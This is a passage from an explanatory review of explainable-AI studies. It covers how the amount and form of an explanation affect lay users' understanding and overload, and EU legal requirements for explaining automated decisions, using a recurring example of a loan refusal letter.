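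The experiment is weak evidence about teaching in stages, because participants seem to have seen small and large houses mixed together instead of mastering the small ones first. Even the better groups were off by over a quarter of the average house price. The participants were also a select group, as another 336 people had failed the screening questions.

Helpfulness ratings would not have revealed any of this, because people rated the four kinds of explanation about equally, including the global formula that misled them most. In earlier interviews with 14 students, one said the corrections would be easier to remember "because there are fewer numbers", while another found the extra sums time-consuming.

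### Detail on request

A designer can let people ask for more explanation instead of deciding in advance how much to give. Springer and Whittaker (2018) recommend this in *Progressive Disclosure* after studying the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also coloured each word as the person typed, to show which words had moved the gauge.

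Before trying the program, the 74 people in the analysis expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate. After writing about an emotional experience with each version, they split 37 to 37 over which they would use again. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting, but ratings on the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire were nearly identical for the two versions, so the study doesn't show that the colours overloaded people.

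Some people preferred the plain gauge because they misunderstood it. Both versions used the same model, which added up scores for individual words, but nearly a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge thought it considered the whole context of their writing. Others turned against the coloured version because they noticed mistakes. One had written that they felt "isolated", and the program marked that word as unimportant, although it was the most negative one they had used.

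Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simple feedback at first, even though it hides possible errors. That benefit seems doubtful, because the E-meter was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and people who lost some confidence in it after seeing the words had good reason to. If a bank hid its model's weak points from Dana, she would find the letter easier to read, but it would be harder for her to appeal the decision.

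Their second study, with 12 students, more strongly supports disclosing information in steps. Some students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most, while others wanted more than the program could show. One pressed a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?", saw the coloured words, and tried to press it again, hoping for "bullet points". Springer and Whittaker propose that the first press show one sentence about the method, the second show the most influential words, and later presses show the remaining words, the data and the model.

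They did not test this sequence, and neither study asked people to predict a rating, so there is no evidence yet that the sequence improves forward simulation. It also relies on people knowing when they need more explanation, but in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiment with causal diagrams, those who chose to see no diagram were the most confident and the least accurate.

### Fewer bends in the curve

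A bar chart with one bar per feature is easy to read but makes each feature's effect look steady. A generalized additive model (GAM) instead gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. It can show, for example, that a second late payment matters more than a fifth, but a model with 12 features gives the reader 12 curves to study. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) combines the two with an algorithm that drops the least useful features, turns nearly straight curves into bars, and smooths the remaining curves.

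They measure the load of such a display in "visual chunks", which are the stretches of a curve between its turning points. A curve that changes direction three times has four chunks. To find out how much other elements count, they timed 305 people reading various displays. A straight line on its own graph came out at 1.83 chunks and a bar at 0.69. A display with one four-chunk curve, one straight-line graph and three bars therefore has a load of

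$$4 + 1.83 + 3 \times 0.69 \approx 7.9,$$

and replacing the straight-line graph with a bar lowers it to about 6.8.

Surprisingly, a straight line takes more effort than one piece, or chunk, of a curved line. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people take in several chunks of a curve together. Even more surprisingly, their fitted equation links more chunks to slightly shorter reading times for a given number of curves. But the number of chunks hardly varied independently of the number of curves, so the data can't separate the two well. The number of curves looks like a safer measure of load than the number of chunks.

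How much this reduces accuracy depends on the data. On two of the four datasets Abdul and colleagues tried, some of the combined displays were about as accurate as the full curves and imposed about as little load as the bars. On another, every reduction in load also reduced accuracy. For the user study, they picked one of the favourable cases, a model of house prices in Boston.

Participants studied one of the three displays and drew what they remembered. They then saw the display again and worked out how much the price would change if one feature changed. People read the combined display faster than the full curves and remembered it better, and it matched the bars on both measures. But they answered the questions about changed features most accurately with the full curves, followed by the combined display and then the bars. Ratings of mental effort did not differ between displays and averaged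 5.77 out of 7.

So the display that took longest to read and was hardest to remember was the most useful while people could look at it. That matters for a refusal letter, which Dana can keep on the table while she decides what to do. A nurse who has to remember how a model behaves during a shift might be better off with the simpler display. None of the participants predicted the price of a new house, so the study doesn't show which display would help with forward simulation. It also included only people who could read charts well. Of the 1,858 who started, 398 passed the chart-reading test.

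### Lessons before use

Another option is to teach people about a model before they have to make decisions with it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) proposes tutorials on deceptive reviews, built from a model so that people can study its patterns. If a tutorial helped people spot deceptive reviews, that would not count as forward simulation, because they might have learned about the reviews without learning to predict what the model would do.

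A tutorial doesn't remove load, and it saves time overall only with repeated use. If a 16-minute lesson saves ten seconds on each decision, a person needs 96 decisions to recover the time spent on it. This could suit a loan officer, but Dana has only one letter. Short lessons don't reliably work. The debugging exercise in *To Err Is AI!* gave no clear benefit. The Explanation Navigator chatbot did better, but it taught people the limits of an explanation rather than how to predict the model.

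### Explanations written for the reader

A language model can turn a chart into a paragraph, answer questions about it and leave out what a particular reader doesn't need. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to explain why a classifier had labelled a product review as fake. They first interviewed ten people about how they judge reviews. They then wrote the cues these people mentioned, such as personal detail, a coherent story and believable emotion, into the language model's instructions.

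In a comparison with 166 people on Prolific, the written explanations got higher ratings than highlighted words for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions. None of the participants predicted how the classifier would label another review.

The written explanations may also be poor guides to the classifier. Naveed and colleagues point out that highlighted words often reflect statistical patterns that mean little to people. If the classifier relies on such patterns, an explanation about coherent stories and believable emotion describes how a person would judge the review. It is easier to read partly because it leaves out these patterns, which a reader would need to know to predict the classifier's output. When the classifier is wrong, a persuasive explanation is also a drawback because it can lead readers to accept the error.

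Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, openly accept this trade-off. They distinguish explanations of how an algorithm reached its decision from explanations of why a recommendation makes sense, and argue that people at work often need the second kind. In their example, a system recommends a change in medication and lists scores of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function, but a nurse wants to know the clinical reason. Their design principles draw on observations and interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and interviews with six AI experts. This is decent evidence of what such staff want, but a good clinical reason for a dose may not be why the model recommended it, and a nurse who reads only the clinical reason can't tell when the two differ. Meske and colleagues themselves ask how to keep such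 explanations faithful.

In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) propose shortening explanations without making them less true by leaving out what the listener already knows. Suppose a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio and its owner asks why. "Because it has to stay cool" is accurate but useless, since she already knows that. She may not know that the cake is too big for the fridge, or that it is cold outside. The robot would use its memory of earlier conversations to guess which fact is new to her.

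Leaving out familiar facts is an attractive idea for a robot that reasons with explicit facts and rules and lives with the same person for years. A bank that writes to Dana once has no record of what she already knows, and its neural network has no list of facts to drop them from. The proposal also needs testing with users, because a wrong guess about what she knows would remove a fact she needs. Summaries of a chatbot's written reasoning carry a similar risk.

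### How much explanation EU law requires

Courts and legislators also have to decide how much explanation people should get. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025). The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment.

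The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court thus treated too much information as a failure to explain, much as researchers on overload do. It suggested that the company could instead describe how far different personal data would have changed the result.

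That is close to a counterfactual, a kind of explanation that people like and that slightly improves their predictions. It could still cause the problems found in experiments, because a company could choose one convenient change out of many and the customer could mistake it for the most important factor. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

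Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Like the Court's ruling, Article 86 doesn't specify how long an explanation should be or require anyone to test whether readers understand it.

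Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements but depends on the same classification of systems, so anyone planning to rely on it should check the dates in the current text.

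## Which people understand more, and which are overloaded sooner?

How well lay users cope with an explanation seems to depend mostly on what they already know about the task. In one experiment, people caught 77% of a model's mistakes when it classified familiar digits, but only 43% when the digits came from a script they didn't know. Personality and experience with AI have made much less difference, and there is little evidence that any one kind of lay user is overloaded sooner than others.

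### Familiar digits and Kannada digits

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, tested the effect of knowledge by giving the same 96 people, all native English speakers, two versions of a task. Participants judged a neural network's readings of handwritten digits, some ordinary and others from Kannada, a script used in southern India. For each digit, they saw the network's answer and, as an explanation, three similar images from its training data. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the answer and how helpful the explanation was. The network is right about 96% of the time, but the researchers chose the 21 digits in each script so that it was wrong on nine.

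| Average result | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the network was right | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Agreement when it was wrong | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Mistakes recognised (%) | 77 | 43 |
| Helpfulness when it was right | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness when it was wrong | 3.49 | 3.71 |
| Seconds when it was right | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds when it was wrong | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The percentages appear to leave out middle ratings. Among the remaining ratings, participants accepted the Kannada mistakes more often than they rejected them. They spent no longer on these mistakes than on those in the familiar script, and they trusted the system equally with both scripts.

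Participants saw a typical example of every digit before each part, so they could compare shapes, but they couldn't know how much a Kannada digit can vary before it becomes a different one. Ford and Keane matched the two sets of images for similarity but didn't test Kannada readers, who might also have found some of those mistakes hard.

They also conclude that the examples helped people judge right answers in the unfamiliar script but not mistakes. The experiment can't show either effect, because everyone saw the examples, but it does show that familiarity matters a lot. Familiarity also mattered when people predicted a drink-driving app better than a matching app about chemicals. A person can also be an expert on one part of an explanation and a beginner on another. Dana knows her own bills better than any loan officer does, but she doesn't know how many late payments are normal.

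### People who enjoy thinking

Psychologists use "need for cognition" to mean how much a person likes effortful thought, not how well they do it. People who score high might work through an explanation more carefully and find it less tiring. Cau and Spano (2025) tested this with 288 people on Prolific in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*. Participants rated how well six statements described them, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun", where agreeing with the second lowered their score. The researchers split them at the median into 143 low scorers and 145 high scorers.

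After eight practice loans with feedback, each participant approved or refused eight more, with a small bonus for every right decision. One group saw only 11 facts about each applicant. A second also saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. The other four groups saw all this plus one type of explanation each: three similar applicants, a chart of feature contributions, an IF-THEN rule or three counterfactuals. Participants rated the difficulty of each loan from 1 to 7, and this rating was the only measure of cognitive load.

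Among people who saw explanations, high and low scorers were about equally accurate and reported about the same load. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, puts the difference in accuracy at no more than about six percentage points. Both groups said the explanation mattered less than the facts about the applicant but more than the model's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

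The model's confidence made a much bigger difference. The averages below are calculated from the results that Cau and Spano give for each loan.

| Model's prediction | Loans | Correct decisions (%) | Load (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 2 | 88 | 3.2 |
| Right, low confidence | 3 | 57 | 3.8 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 1 | 28 | 3.5 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 2 | 21 | 3.4 |

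When the model was confidently wrong, about four in five people followed it, and they found those loan decisions easier than the ones where it was right but unsure. The differences in load are small, but they suggest that low load shouldn't be treated as a sign of understanding, because a decision can also feel easy when someone has stopped checking.

None of the six kinds of assistance led to significantly higher accuracy than the others. People rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than the chart of contributions, yet Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals lowered load when the model was right. That finding comes from an unplanned analysis, in which the difference in load between right and wrong predictions was larger with counterfactuals. This could also happen if counterfactuals made wrong predictions feel harder and right ones no easier.

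Cau and Spano also say that counterfactuals improved accuracy overall. They report an effect of +0.87 in log-odds, with an adjustment of −0.84 when the model was right. If the first figure applies to wrong predictions, as it normally would in such an analysis, counterfactuals would have had almost no effect when the model was right. The benefit would then come almost entirely from people rejecting the model's mistakes. That would be valuable, but the model was wrong about only three of the eight loans.

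Earlier research on need for cognition is mixed. In a nutrition experiment that Cau and Spano cite, people who scored low on it did worse and found the task more demanding, as one would expect if they were overloaded sooner. In another, on solving mazes, the trait made no difference to how much people over-relied on an AI. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait matters less when a task is hard for everyone. The bonus may also have given low scorers a reason to think harder than usual.

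### Making reluctant readers look

People with a low need for cognition, meaning they dislike effortful thought, may never open an explanation. In *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) tried to get students who scored low on both this trait and conscientiousness to open explanations. The students used a tutoring program that taught them an algorithm and gave them hints, with optional pages explaining why it chose each hint.

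For 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically, and a message encouraged them to stay if they closed the explanation too soon. The other 16 had to click a button to open it, and nine of them never did. The students who got the automatic explanations looked at them for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds for the others. They also made 70% of the possible improvement between a test before the session and one after it, compared with 20%.

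This gap in learning is nearly three standard deviations, far more than half a minute of extra reading per hint would normally produce. The finding needs to be replicated with more students. The test was about the algorithm, so it also doesn't show whether students could predict the program's next hint.

Bahel and colleagues also didn't give the same version to students with high scores, who might have benefited just as much. But an earlier experiment with the program gives some reason to treat them differently, because highly conscientious students learned more without the explanations.

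### When guidance gets in the way

Instructional psychologists have better evidence that people need different amounts of help. Guidance that helps beginners can stop helping, or even do harm, as they learn more, which is called the expertise reversal effect. Kalyuga's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* relates this to working memory. Guidance reduces the load on beginners, but people who already know the material may learn better without it.

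*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (2024) describes a case from coordinate geometry in which beginners did better on a test after studying worked examples than after practising on problems, while more knowledgeable students did about equally well after either.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, which combined 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, found that the effect of guidance fully reverses with prior knowledge. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, more guidance improved learning by 0.505 standard deviations among people with little prior knowledge and reduced it by 0.428 among people with a lot. The reversal may also depend on the type of test. In *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), an experiment with 93 students learning statistics, it appeared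 when students had to apply what they had learned but not when they had to remember it.

The closest match in AI research is *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja et al., 2022), in which 30 people built a house in the video game Minecraft with an AI teammate. Each person worked once without explanations, once with a short phrase describing what the teammate was doing, and once with a decision tree showing how it chose its actions. The researchers split participants into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" based on how fast they had built the house alone.

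Novices finished faster with the short phrase than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. Adding the teammate's guesses about the participant's plans also slowed experts, but made no significant difference to novices. This is the opposite of what we would expect if novices were overloaded first. Paleja and colleagues think the experts already had a good idea of what the teammate would do, so the display mostly distracted them.

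The groups were small, and the researchers defined them after looking at the data. Even the novices had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, and the groups differed in how well they played, not in what they knew about AI. The outcome measure was speed, so the tree may have taught people something they had no time to use while building. In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it, and the tree helped them predict the teammate's next action.

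*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar result. Experienced users averaged 125.0 points without explanations and 114.2 with them, but there were only 38 results and the difference could be chance. An expertise reversal for AI explanations is therefore plausible but not established. Both experiments also involved people acting in real time, so the findings may not apply to people who can stop and read an explanation, such as a refusal letter.

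*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, concludes almost the reverse, that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. Both can be true, because a worked example supplies knowledge that beginners lack, whereas using a list of feature contributions often requires prior knowledge. A loan officer can see that −14 for late payments is unusually harsh, but Dana doesn't know what a typical value would be.

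### Age, education and experience with AI

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) looked for differences among 149 lay users. Participants spent 20 minutes checking online comments that a model had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with the ten most important words highlighted in each. They then rated their understanding and took a test scored out of 15.

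Gender and experience with AI had no measurable effect on test scores. Older people scored lower, by about two points for every 30 years. Age, gender and experience together explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. Age and five personality traits together explained 11%. Openness to new ideas was the only trait that mattered, and more open people did slightly worse. How well people thought they understood the model had almost no correlation with their scores (0.014).

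The effect of age may not reflect how well people understood the models, because some questions covered how to use the website. The study found no effect of AI experience, but almost everyone rated theirs between 1 and 4 out of 10, so it mostly compared people who knew little with people who knew slightly more. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that fine-grained personalisation is probably a distraction.

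Education has a clearer link with preferences than with understanding. In Ahn and colleagues' survey, where people ranked six explanations of decisions such as a refused loan, those with more education were more likely to find the complete explanation understandable. But neither education nor any other personal characteristic predicted the load caused by how an explanation presented its information. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues, 2025) found that knowledge of a product had only a weak influence on how people wanted software explained. Most preferred short texts with moderate detail.

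Results conflict on whether lay users do better with text or visual explanations. In a 2021 study by Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues, lay users preferred visual explanations but did better with written ones. *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024) found no such difference among non-experts, while experts understood text better than a graph. The two studies used different visuals, and a poorly designed graph can be harder to understand than a clear sentence for experts and lay users alike.

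Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers, seems likely to matter more than any of these traits, but experiments often exclude the people with low numeracy who would show its effect. The study that simplified curves into bars, for instance, included only people who passed a chart-reading test. This makes sense for comparing two charts, but it means the results provide little evidence about applicants who can't read either one.

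### When sorting readers pays off

Adapting explanations is worthwhile only if the readers differ enough. The classroom figures give a rough idea of how much there is to gain. Let $e$ be the share of readers who already know the subject well. Giving everyone extra guidance changes average learning by

$$0.505(1-e) - 0.428e,$$

while giving it only to beginners changes it by $0.505(1-e)$. The gain from sorting people correctly is therefore $0.428e$.

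Sorting users by experience adds about 0.21 standard deviations if half the users of a hospital system are experienced, but 0.02 if only 5% of a bank's applicants know how credit scoring works. Mistakes in sorting could easily cancel out the smaller gain. These figures come from classrooms and may not apply to AI explanations, but sorting should still help less when few users are experts. A bank writing to the public can write for beginners and let the few experts skip a paragraph.

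Adapting explanations to readers' knowledge of the task is well supported when readers differ in that knowledge, as doctors and patients do. Adapting them to need for cognition or conscientiousness is not yet well supported, because the encouraging result comes from 36 students and the much larger loan experiment found no effect. The effect of age is small and comes from a single study, but an older reader's trouble with a website is still worth fixing. Letting readers choose how much information they see is only a partial solution, because many choose more than helps them.

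Ford and Keane suggest telling non-experts how much the members of a category vary, which their participants didn't know about Kannada digits. In Dana's letter, this could be a sentence explaining that most approved applicants had no more than one late payment. Researchers could easily test whether people who read that sentence predict the next decision better.
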